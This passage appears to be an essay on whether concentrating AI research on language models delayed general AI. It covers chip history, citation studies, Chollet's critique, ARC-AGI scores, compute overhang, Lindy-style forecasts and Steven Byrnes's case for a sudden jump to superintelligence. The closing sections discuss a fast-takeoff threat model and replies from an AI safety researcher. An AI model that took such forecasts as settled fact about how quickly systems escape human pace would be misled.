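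The Switchboard experiments also show what the networks of the 1990s had lacked. A network with a single hidden layer had an error rate of 25.7%, not much better than the Gaussian mixtures. A network with seven hidden layers and about the same number of weights had an error rate of 19.6%, and better training labels accounted for most of the remaining improvement. Deep networks took a lot of computation to train, and graphics chips made training ten to a hundred times faster. Hinton and colleagues say that neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms had been adequate two decades earlier.

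But researchers also lacked some of the knowledge they needed. The first successful teams trained their networks one layer at a time on unlabelled data before the main training. Researchers later found they could skip this step if they had plenty of labelled speech and chose the size of the random starting weights carefully. Convolutional networks had also shown early promise in speech, but researchers abandoned them. Deng and colleagues think this was probably because the filters ran across time, where the hidden Markov model already handled variation, instead of across frequency, where they help with differences between speakers. If more people had worked on neural networks, they might have noticed this sooner, but each experiment would still have been slow.

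The switch took only about three years from the first small test, partly because it replaced a single component. Engineers could keep their search software, language models and test sets. Some of the earlier work on hidden Markov models also helped the neural networks. Engineers used the old system to label every slice of speech for the new one, and in the Bing experiments, more accurate old systems produced more accurate networks.

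### Silicon and its rivals

Concentration worked much better in computer chips. The first transistor, made in 1947, used germanium, but by the late 1960s the industry had largely settled on silicon. Silicon tolerates more heat and forms a stable insulating oxide, which makes it easier to put many transistors on one chip. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the rate to every two years, and the industry roughly kept to that pace for decades.

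No single company could have developed each new generation of chips alone. A new generation needs new lenses, light sources, chemicals and testing machines, and if one of them is late, the others are of little use. In the early 1990s the American chip industry began to publish a shared roadmap, which became international at the end of the decade and ran until 2016. It set out what chip makers would need over roughly the next fifteen years and marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. Suppliers could then start on a machine long before anyone ordered it. The roadmap committed the industry to shared targets but left companies free to compete over how to meet them.

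Gallium arsenide was silicon's most promising rival for fast computers, since electrons move through it several times more easily. Seymour Cray, the leading designer of supercomputers, used it for his Cray-3, but his company went bankrupt in 1995. Gallium arsenide has no oxide as good as silicon's, its wafers are brittle and expensive, and silicon kept improving. Manufacturers used it instead in lasers and in the radio amplifiers of mobile phones. Silicon carbide and gallium nitride, which handle high voltages well, are now common in electric cars and fast chargers.

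These markets paid for the development of rival materials, which therefore did not depend on support from the silicon industry. Silicon chip makers also borrowed from the rivals. In the 2000s they added germanium to parts of silicon transistors to speed them up, and replaced the silicon dioxide in the most critical layer with a hafnium compound. The industry never switched entirely to another material.

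No one knows how good gallium arsenide could have become, because it never received as much investment as silicon. The same is true of the reactor designs that lost to light-water reactors. But silicon had decades of improvement left, and achieving it required many separate suppliers to coordinate. Under those conditions, splitting the money among several materials would probably have slowed everyone down.

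### Evidence across the sciences

A few famous cases can mislead, so studies that cover many fields are useful. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They argue that when too many papers appear at once, overloaded readers fall back on work they already know, and new ideas face too much competition to gain a following gradually.

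To see whether papers opened new directions, they used a disruption score. It takes the later papers that cite a given paper but none of its sources, subtracts those that cite both, and divides by the number of papers that cite either. If 30 papers cite only the new work, 10 cite both and 60 cite only its sources, the score is (30 − 10) / 100, or 0.2. A positive score suggests that the paper has displaced earlier work. Their fitted estimates change greatly with the size of the field:

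| Papers published in the field that year | Papers with a positive disruption score | Correlation between one year's 50 most-cited papers and the next year's |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.74 |

In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. Artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest subjects in the data.

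Chu and Evans controlled for time and still found an effect of field size. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, they acknowledge that they cannot rule out the reverse explanation, that a small field grows because it discovers fruitful ideas. Citations are also an imperfect measure of progress, because if everyone builds on one very good method, the disruption score falls even though the field may be advancing quickly.

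AlexNet seems to contradict the study, since a large field adopted a new method within a year. In a blog post, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), the physicist Stephen Hsu finds the argument very plausible but makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can check for itself, such as deep learning. The data partly support this exception. Among papers from 1980 that eventually reached the top 0.1% of their field, the typical one took nine years to get there in a small field but less than a year in a very large one. Large fields can adopt an idea very quickly once its value is obvious, but an idea that needs years of work before it outperforms other methods, as neural networks did, has a harder time gaining acceptance.

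*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) comes closer to a real experiment. Its title alludes to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth wins when its opponents die. The study covers 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at an average age of 61. It compares 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had recently worked with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive. The two groups of subfields had followed the same path before the deaths, so the difference afterwards is probably an effect of the deaths.

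The dead scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, and everyone else published 8.6% more. The collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so a subfield with 100 papers would go to roughly 105, though the team could not confidently distinguish this overall rise from zero. Among non-collaborators, the number of papers that ended up in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, the largest increase, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not grow.

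Much of the new work came from outsiders, who addressed the subfield's central questions but drew on a different literature. The leading scientists had rarely sat on grant committees or edited journals, so they do not seem to have kept rivals out directly. More likely, outsiders did not want to challenge them. In an earlier summary, Azoulay and colleagues conclude that star scientists keep their position "a bit too long".

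The three economists warn against applying their results to fields organised differently from the life sciences, and AI now depends heavily on a few large companies. Still, the revival of neural networks looks similar in that most of the researchers came from outside computer science. In a 1990 survey that Olazaran cites, 18% of neural-network researchers came from computer science, 34% from electrical engineering and 19% from the physical sciences. A dominant approach may do more damage by discouraging newcomers than by taking up the time of people already in the field.

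### Forgotten failures and cheap tests

Historians write about neural networks because the approach eventually succeeded. Approaches that were rightly neglected leave fewer traces. According to Communications of the ACM, a 1996 textbook presented artificial life, which included evolving populations of programs, as one of the three main approaches to AI, alongside symbolic AI and neural networks. Few people now ask what was lost by neglecting it. Marvin Denicoff, who funded AI research at ONR, told Olazaran he had often heard researchers plead for one more year and one more million dollars. Presumably, most of them were not close to a breakthrough comparable to deep learning.

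Acemoglu's warning about hindsight applies here too. Garvey points out in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018) that insiders and developers have written most histories of AI. The people who kept believing in neural networks are now among the most famous in the field, and their accounts naturally stress the years when others ignored them.

The cases also lack a counterfactual, since nobody can rerun the 1970s with a tenth of ARPA's money going to neural networks. The closest substitute is the time between each breakthrough and the point when its prerequisites were available, which was perhaps a decade for back-propagation but only about two years for AlexNet. This measure slightly understates how much concentration may have slowed progress, because a larger neural-network community might also have produced the prerequisites sooner.

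Modest support was evidently enough to keep neural network research going, though not to develop it quickly. The support came from several independent sources, so no single refusal could end the research. The decisive tests also took little compute, whereas a typical notable language model of 2023 used almost 30,000 times as many operations as AlexNet.

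## Whether the focus on language models has delayed general AI

The best-known claim that language models have held AI back comes from François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC tests of reasoning. In a June 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Chollet, then at Google, said that OpenAI had set back progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) by "probably like 5-10 years". *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) was still repeating the remark on TechRadar in October 2026. Chollet's reasons are easier to check than his estimate of the delay, because hardly anyone has tried the alternatives at a comparable scale.

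### Chollet's argument

Chollet blamed closed publishing and misdirected attention for delaying general AI. OpenAI stopped explaining how it built its best models and other laboratories followed, so researchers could no longer build on the latest work. OpenAI also set off enthusiasm for language models, which "sucked the oxygen out of the room". That enthusiasm would delay general AI only if language models were a poor route to it, and Chollet called them an off-ramp. He also said that progress was faster in 2015 or 2016, when a thousand times fewer people worked on AI, because they explored more directions.

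The thousandfold figure can't be literally right, because AI already made up 40% of computer science papers in 2017 by Lu and colleagues' broad count. The comparison of speeds is harder to settle. The transformer came out of that more open-ended period, and Gundlach and colleagues credit it with most of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023. But Epoch AI found that capabilities improved faster after reasoning models appeared in 2024.

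The evidence on attention is mixed too. Language models' share of papers grew, but the number of papers on other topics also increased. Chollet complained that the new resources were going to language models "instead of everything else they could be going to". Much of that money came because chatbots had succeeded, however, and investors might never have offered it to anything else. Language models more clearly took researchers from other work, since a person who joins a chatbot company usually leaves another project.

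The weakest part of the claim is the size of the delay, five to ten years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 19 months before the interview. Even if the whole field had achieved nothing useful in those months, it would have lost little more than a year and a half. Counting from GPT-3 in 2020 gives four years. A delay of five to ten years would therefore require the field to stay on the wrong path long after 2024.

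The claimed delay of five to ten years is more plausible the later general AI arrives. If it arrives in 2030, the claim implies that it would otherwise have arrived between 2020 and 2025, at most three years after ChatGPT's release and in a field with far less funding. That is believable only if another approach was already close to success in 2022, and none was visibly close. If general AI arrives in 2045, the implied date is between 2035 and 2040, which is much easier to accept.

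### What secrecy does by itself

Secrecy and concentration can occur separately. If ten companies each developed a different architecture and told nobody what they had learned, the field would be varied but slow, because each company would repeat the others' mistakes. The transformer spread while the field was open but becoming less varied. The narrowing that Lu and colleagues measured began in 2017, when leading laboratories still published most of their results. OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which left out the technical details, appeared only in 2023.

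Mike Knoop, who founded the ARC Prize with Chollet, argued in the same interview that open sharing had produced the transformer. He sees closed research as a bet that one laboratory will make the next breakthrough alone. Knoop also pointed out that Google's Gemini paper gave no technical detail on how the model handled long texts. This weakens Chollet's statement that OpenAI changed the field "single-handedly", because Google had valuable models and its own reasons to withhold details.

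Secrecy seems to delay rivals only briefly when they know that something works and already have similar systems. OpenAI presented its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how to train one. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model along with its method. An unusual idea that one company has tried and shelved could stay hidden for much longer. Chollet said that large laboratories had tried his ARC puzzles, got bad results and published nothing. But researchers in open fields also tend to leave failures unpublished.

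The ARC Prize, which requires winners to release their solutions, received 90 papers in 2025 (ARC Prize) and 708 in 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Over 8,000 teams entered the 2026 competitions. Public research on unfamiliar kinds of reasoning has therefore expanded while the leading companies have remained secretive.

### Other arguments for a wider search

Llion Jones, who helped write the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, now works at the Tokyo company Sakana AI. In a talk reported by VentureBeat, Jones blamed pressure for the narrowing of research. Investors want returns, academics choose safe projects, and researchers rush out papers because they assume that three or four other groups are doing nearly the same work. The transformer came from lunchtime conversations and whiteboard sketches, with no demands from management. Jones also thinks today's models are so good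 that they have "stopped us from looking for better".

Suppose four groups work on the same problem, and each has an independent 50% chance of solving it. At least one succeeds 94% of the time, compared with 87.5% for three groups. The fourth group's duplicated effort adds only about 6 percentage points, so it would contribute more on another equally valuable problem if its chance of success there is better than about 6%. In practice, groups that use the same method are likely to fail for the same reasons, so the fourth group would add even less.

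Jones does not want the field to abandon transformers. MUIP's *Beyond the Transformer* (2026), an account of a March 2026 talk, quotes him saying that he has not "suddenly become anti-Transformer". He recommends that companies give a few teams 5 to 10% freedom to do research without pressure. He says too few people work on two problems, learning from less data and applying what was learned in new settings. A teenager learns to drive with perhaps a millionth of the data that a self-driving car needs, and can then drive in other countries, which a car trained in California cannot.

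The same talk contains evidence for the other side. Jones had given up on building his own machine-learning framework because it was too complex. A year later he tried again with Claude writing over 95% of the code, and had a usable prototype within weeks. He then redesigned it and finished a working version over a long weekend. People looking for a successor to the transformer can now work much faster because of tools that came from concentrating on transformers.

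*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues, including LeCun (2026), makes a stronger claim. One section opens with "Homogeneity kills research" and states that progress is fastest when people explore a greater diversity of solutions, but the paper offers no measurement to support this. It also rejects general intelligence as a goal and proposes that developers aim for systems that learn new, useful skills quickly. Its objection is therefore that the field is pursuing the wrong goal, not that it will reach general AI late.

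Part of the paper's case against autoregressive models is a formula from a 2024 lecture by LeCun. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and errors are independent and never corrected, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time and one of 10,000 tokens almost never is. If the model notices and repairs 99% of its errors, the effective rate falls to one in 100,000, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is correct 90% of the time. Reasoning models do often correct themselves, so this calculation describes a weakness of models that can't, not a general limit on long answers.

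LeCun's preferred alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture. One network turns part of a scene into a short list of numbers, and another predicts the list for a missing or future part, rather than its tokens or pixels. For a video of a tree in the wind, a model that predicts pixels has to guess the position of every leaf, while one that predicts the list can leave the leaves out and keep what matters for acting, such as where the trunk is. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this to help systems plan and adapt, but they say it is still an open question which architecture adapts best.

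In a 2024 post reproduced in New Savanna's *Is AI about to enter a period of stagnation* (2024), LeCun also advises managers to shield promising but unconventional projects from senior executives, because "A watched pot never boils." The transformer's origin fits this advice, but later progress fits it less well because much of it came from expensive, carefully planned training runs.

Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", argued in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that language models imitate what people say and do not learn from what happens when they act. In his view, they have no goal, so they cannot find out whether they were right. Reinforcement learning partly answers this objection, because a model gets that feedback when a program it writes fails its tests. The objection still applies after release, when most models' weights stop changing.

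Many researchers shared these doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, included a survey of 475 people in its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. 76% of them thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general AI. The question was about scaling, not lost time, so a respondent could doubt that scaling would be enough and still think that language models were the most useful thing to work on in 2025. Most of the results that bear on Chollet's claim also came later.

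### The ARC-AGI record

Chollet's own tests are a fair check on his claim. He designed the first, now called ARC-AGI-1, to resist memorisation, before language models became prominent. In 2024 he argued that beating it would take new ideas. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find this easy, and memorised facts help little. ARC-AGI-2 uses harder puzzles of the same kind.

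ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system's inputs as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal moves. The system has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Its score compares the number of actions it takes with the number people needed on their first attempt.

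In 2024 Chollet said that existing technology had reached a plateau, and Knoop expected ARC to take years to solve. The scores since then are:

| Test | Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% | |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% | |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | |
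| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | best model at launch | 0.5% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 81.2% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the adapted version also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

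The software around a model can matter more than the model itself. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and plan with it. This software raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95% without changing the model's weights. The low scores of early 2026 therefore understated what existing models could do, and part of the later rise came from using those models better.

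Targeted training also inflates some scores. According to an article reposted by wjfox and funkervogt in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Chollet believes OpenAI spent tens of millions of dollars on computing in 2025 to prepare models for ARC-AGI-2, partly by generating more puzzles like the public ones. He called this brute force. Such training cannot explain recent results in mathematics, because models had no worked solutions to study. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks. According to Faisal, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859.

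These results refute the idea that the approach had stalled in 2024. They cannot show whether a more varied field would have got further by now, because they all come from a field focused on language models. They also do not settle whether the approach will reach general capability. ARC Prize says of GPT-6 Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. It plans to release a fourth test in early 2027 that focuses on inventing new ideas.

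Learning efficiency is one question that remains unsettled. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who finished each level as its baseline. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The organisers had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. But the measure counts only actions inside the game, not the vast amount of text and practice used to train the model beforehand. Jones's complaint about the teenage driver concerns that training, so the result does not answer it.

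### Whether reasoning models are what Chollet criticised

Chollet's main technical objection in 2024 was that a language model cannot learn anything new once its training has ended. He pointed to Jack Cole, who gave a small language model (240 million parameters) a little extra training on each puzzle before it answered. It scored about 35% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. Chollet thought the best system would combine learned building blocks with a deeper search for the program that solves the puzzle.

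Six months later OpenAI announced o3. Chollet credited it with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison, 2024). A version that used 172 times as much computing power reached 87.5%. In 2025, according to The Decoder, Chollet attributed the progress to test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts to a problem while working on it, and not to larger models. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he still held that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization".

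On this account, he was right about pretraining. In the four years between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, the score on his puzzles rose only from 0% to 5%. But that is not enough to show that OpenAI delayed the field. Reasoning models are still language models that write one token at a time, most of them are transformers, and OpenAI built the first of them. The paradigm changed a good deal in training but not in architecture. If laboratories could add the missing ability to language models within months of the interview, those models were not an off-ramp, at least as far as ARC is concerned.

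Marcus (2026) draws a different conclusion, that GPT-6 Astra supports his long-held view that AI needs symbolic models of the world. ARC Prize found that the system described unfamiliar games in a compact notation of its own, with entries for positions, rules and planned moves. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus calls this "extraordinarily vindicating", but adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the system works or how robust the ability is. The software from Zeng and colleagues supports him to some extent, because it gained so much by making models write explicit programs. Symbols evidently help, but a neural network wrote those programs, so developers did not have to leave language models to get the benefit.

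Chollet said in September 2026 that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and he brought forward his forecast for general AI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). In February he had expected ARC-AGI-3 to last about a year, according to a post quoted in a Hacker News discussion with intenex. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in the adapted setup after little more than five months. An earlier arrival also makes the claim of a five-to-ten-year delay harder to defend, because it moves the date when general AI would otherwise have appeared further into the past.

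Chollet's current criticism is milder. In a 2026 interview summarised by Summify, he said that scaling language models produces results but is not necessarily the best path. His company, Ndea, is trying to replace the curves that neural networks fit to data with the shortest symbolic model that explains the data. If this approach worked, it might need far fewer examples. His claim is now about efficiency, and it could be true even if language models reach general capability first.

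### What the alternatives have received and shown

Investors have put substantial money into other approaches since 2025, including roughly $2 billion into the world-model companies AMI and World Labs, but this is a small part of the total. MUIP cites figures from the research firm CB Insights showing that half of the world's startup investment in 2025 went to AI, and half of that went to just six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

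Some researchers are leaving language models of their own accord. AsiaOne's *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, who had studied language models for over seven years and felt that only applications were left. He gave up his doctorate to found Overworld, which builds game worlds that respond as a player moves through them. Kitcher's model predicts this kind of departure from a crowded field. The investor behind Overworld has also backed Causal Labs, which forecasts weather, and Extropic, which designs chips suited to world models.

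So far the results are specialised. Players can walk through doors in Overworld's scenes, which Castricato says no other world model allows. Sakana's continuous thought machine, a neural network whose units synchronise somewhat as neurons do, gives well-calibrated confidence estimates. When it was 80% confident that a picture showed a cat, it was right 80% of the time. None of these systems yet rivals language models across many kinds of task, but the world-model companies are young, so their record is weak evidence against them.

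The most direct evidence of a delay would be a neglected method that works very well and needs only the computers of ten years ago. The closest test of this is AlexNot, which Case and Danger built without a neural network and describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It searches for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples, and prefers the one that compresses them best. It scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time per puzzle, which cost $0.000035. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 competition's winner scored 24% on a different, hidden set, at about $0.20 per puzzle.

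A purely symbolic program thus got much further than the field's neglect of the approach would suggest, and hardware did not prevent anyone from building it earlier. Combined with the 2025 winner's neural network, it reached 31.5%. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI, and they used Claude to help with the code and research. The best systems also score far higher, with the 2026 winner reaching 91.25% on the hidden puzzles while running offline within the competition's limits on computing power.

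## How quickly a new approach could take over

If language models stall before they reach general capability, someone will have to find a better approach and scale it up. Concentration probably slows the search because fewer people are looking, but it may speed up the scaling because a new approach could use the data centres that companies built for language models.

### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is a stock of existing computing power that a newly found method can use at once. Writers use the term in several ways. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* is about running finished systems. If plenty of hardware exists when someone writes the software for a powerful AI, many copies can soon run, but if hardware is still expensive, the first such systems will be rare. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* stresses new algorithms that use existing computers far more efficiently. *Taboo “compute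 overhang”* adds a version that applies before general AI exists, in which there is an overhang if developers could find a sufficient algorithm before their training runs are as large as they could quickly make them.

Concentrating on language models can create an overhang of computing power that a new method could use. Language models improve with scale, so investors pay for more chips and the largest training runs keep growing. A better method may exist only in small experiments, or nobody may have thought of it yet. Once a company recognises that method's value, it can train it at the scale language models have reached by then.

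If the computing power used in training runs grows by a factor of g each year, a method found n years later starts with gⁿ times as much. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth for leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four- to sixfold. Over four years, fivefold growth gives 5⁴, or 625 times as much computing power, and the range gives 256 to 1,296 times. The slower rate of 4.1-fold a year, which Gundlach and colleagues used for notable models, gives about 280 times.

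An overhang of computing power can make up for much of the time lost in a slow search for a better method. Suppose the better method needs 10²⁶ operations to reach general capability, and the largest training runs use 10²⁴. If someone finds the method today and runs grow fivefold a year, they will reach the required size in 2.9 years. If concentration delays the discovery by four years, the largest runs will already use 6.25 × 10²⁶ operations, so the first large run with the new method will be enough. The four-year delay therefore delays general capability by only about a year, but it also removes the 2.9 years in which people could have watched the method improve.

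A more varied field might find the method sooner but attract less money. If its training runs only doubled in size each year, it would need 6.6 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, even if it found the method immediately. The concentrated field would reach that scale after four years.

A new method would inherit only part of that growth. Epoch AI estimates that leading language models' training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, which accounts for a factor of 3.8 over four years, but a method found earlier could have had longer runs too. The remaining factor of about 160 comes from more and better chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, or 39-fold in four years. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's AI hardware, but Epoch AI points out that their growth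 will depend more on total chip production as that share rises. An overhang that builds up from now on could therefore be much smaller than 625-fold.

The hardware also has to suit the new method. If existing chips perform its operations at a quarter of the usual speed, a 625-fold increase is effectively only about 156-fold.

### The Lindy estimate

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that the need for a new paradigm would not push general AI far into the future. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they have now done. If someone invents a successor in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly provide enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain.

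Alexander estimates when a successor might appear using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Transformers are nine years old, so the rule suggests nine more years before an equally important advance. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it suggests 16 more years.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed the same rule, and *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) examines the reasoning behind it. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and assumed that his visit fell at a random point in the Wall's life. This gave a 50% chance that the Wall would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years after his visit.

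Let t be the age of an approach and T its total lifetime. If the present is a random point in that lifetime, the fraction t/T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The approach lasts more than s further years if T is greater than t + s, which is the same as t/T being less than t/(t + s). So

P(lasts more than s further years) = t / (t + s)

and the chance of a successor within s years is s/(t + s). Setting this to one quarter gives 4s = t + s, so s = t/3.

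| Approach and age in 2026 | 25% chance of a successor within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning, 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer, 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning, 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks general AI needs another advance this large should see a 25% chance of it within three to five years. That is about as soon as people who think language models are enough expect general AI. Alexander argues that fields usually add researchers fast enough to keep the time between advances roughly constant, even as easy discoveries run out. AI has added researchers unusually quickly, and AI systems may soon help with the research, so Alexander treats the estimate as an upper bound on the wait.

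The rule supports long waits just as well, since it gives the transformer a 25% chance of lasting more than 27 further years without an equal successor. It also estimates the time until any advance as large as the transformer, which may not be the advance that general capability requires. If general capability required two such advances, the wait would be longer.

Caves objects that no rule can predict how long something will last from its age alone. For a woman celebrating her 50th birthday, Gott's formula gives a one-in-three chance of living past 150. The formula goes wrong because it ignores which lifetimes were plausible to begin with. Under ordinary probability theory, learning something's age only rules out lifetimes shorter than that age.

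The formula makes more sense for someone who knows very little about how often such advances occur. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that the pattern arises even when the chance of an ending is the same every year, as long as nobody knows what that chance is. For example, suppose breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate r, and every value of r seemed equally likely at the start. After t years without one, high rates are less plausible, and the probability density for r is t · e^(−rt). At a given rate, the chance of waiting at least another s years is e^(−rs). Averaging this over all rates, weighted by that density, gives t/(t + s) again.

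### Counting effort instead of years

The formula also leaves out how much anyone is looking for a successor. One way to include this is to replace the years with amounts of effort. If E is the past effort and e the future effort, the chance of finding a successor becomes e/(E + e). Starting from nine years without a successor to the transformer, the results differ greatly:

| Yearly effort spent looking for a successor | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
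|---|---|---|
| Doubles every three years | 1.1 years | 2.7 years |
| Stays constant | 3 years | 9 years |
| Halves every three years | never | never |

In the last row, total future effort is only a seventh of past effort, so the chance of ever finding a successor is one in eight. Alexander's upper bound therefore holds only if search effort is not shrinking.

Khanbayov and Kurban found that the number of conference papers without the language-model keyword nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025, which is encouraging and matches the first row. But most of that research wasn't aimed at replacing language models, and a few well-equipped teams could matter more than thousands of papers. Nobody has a good measure of effort to use in the formula.

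### Alternatives in reserve

Alexander expects a stall to last only a few months because laboratories already have proposals for new paradigms "lying around" and would try them until one worked. Alexander therefore thinks the best forecast is to extend the current trend, whether or not language models can sustain it.

Reasoning models are the best example so far of a new approach taking over. Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow until they arrived. But they changed the training and kept the transformer, so they are weak evidence of how quickly laboratories could replace the architecture or give up predicting text.

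The argument also depends on earlier exploration. If a laboratory has ten untested ideas, each with an independent 10% chance of restarting progress, there is a 65% chance that at least one will work. With three ideas, the chance is 27%. Many of the best-developed alternatives, such as recurrent layers and text diffusion, mainly make language models faster or cheaper, which would help if cost were the obstacle. If language models lacked something more basic, such as the ability to keep learning after training, these alternatives might stall for the same reason.

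A few months also leaves little time for failed attempts. A training run at the largest scale can itself take months, and methods that do better only at scale may need several runs. A laboratory would have to test ideas in parallel, with less computing power for each, or guess correctly which one to try first.

### The case for a sudden jump

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, expects a much more abrupt change. He argued in 2025 that language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. For example, he suggested that they could not found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He expects a different approach to succeed, probably within 5 to 25 years, by using what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

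Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and he sees it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random. About 25,000 genes specify the whole body, so the instructions for the brain cannot be very long. People invented farming, science and rockets with a brain design that has changed little since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. Byrnes infers that a fairly compact algorithm for general intelligence exists and that nobody has found it yet.

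Byrnes guesses that a single consumer graphics card could run the algorithm at human level and human speed, and could even train it. Training would take about a thousandth of the computing power that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the new system would need about 2 × 10²². If he is right, developers already have far more computing power than they would need. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, enough to train 25,000 such systems.

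His most disputed estimate is that only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive results from superintelligence, so a team of 30 would need a year at most. The forecast *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for a similar gap.

Byrnes expects so little work because language models learn largely by imitating human text. This makes them useful early but, in his view, ties them to what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work out nearly everything for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It would look unimpressive for a long time, especially next to language models. By the time it could do valuable work that language models could not, most of its parts would be in place. More training, more copies and faster chips would then take it well past human level. He estimates that it would go from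 seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in at most about two years, and thinks a single training run might be enough.

He also cannot think of an obstacle that would let such a system produce impressive results but still keep it from reaching superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of work. Once researchers understood the brain's algorithm in outline, they could draw on some 100,000 existing papers about its details.

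### Replies to Byrnes

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research replied that weaker versions of the new approach would come before a complete one. Developers would use these early versions, perhaps combined with language models, and progress would depart from existing trends gradually. He argued that this would hold even if the approach had a simple core. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, yet researchers took years to get from that core to today's systems.

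Greenblatt also names an obstacle of the kind Byrnes could not think of. An early version of a new approach might be a thousand times less efficient than the brain, and researchers would need time to close the gap. It would probably work first on a very large cluster. Greenblatt expects someone to use much more hardware to train a system that can automate large parts of AI research, and he expects this to happen more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a graphics card.

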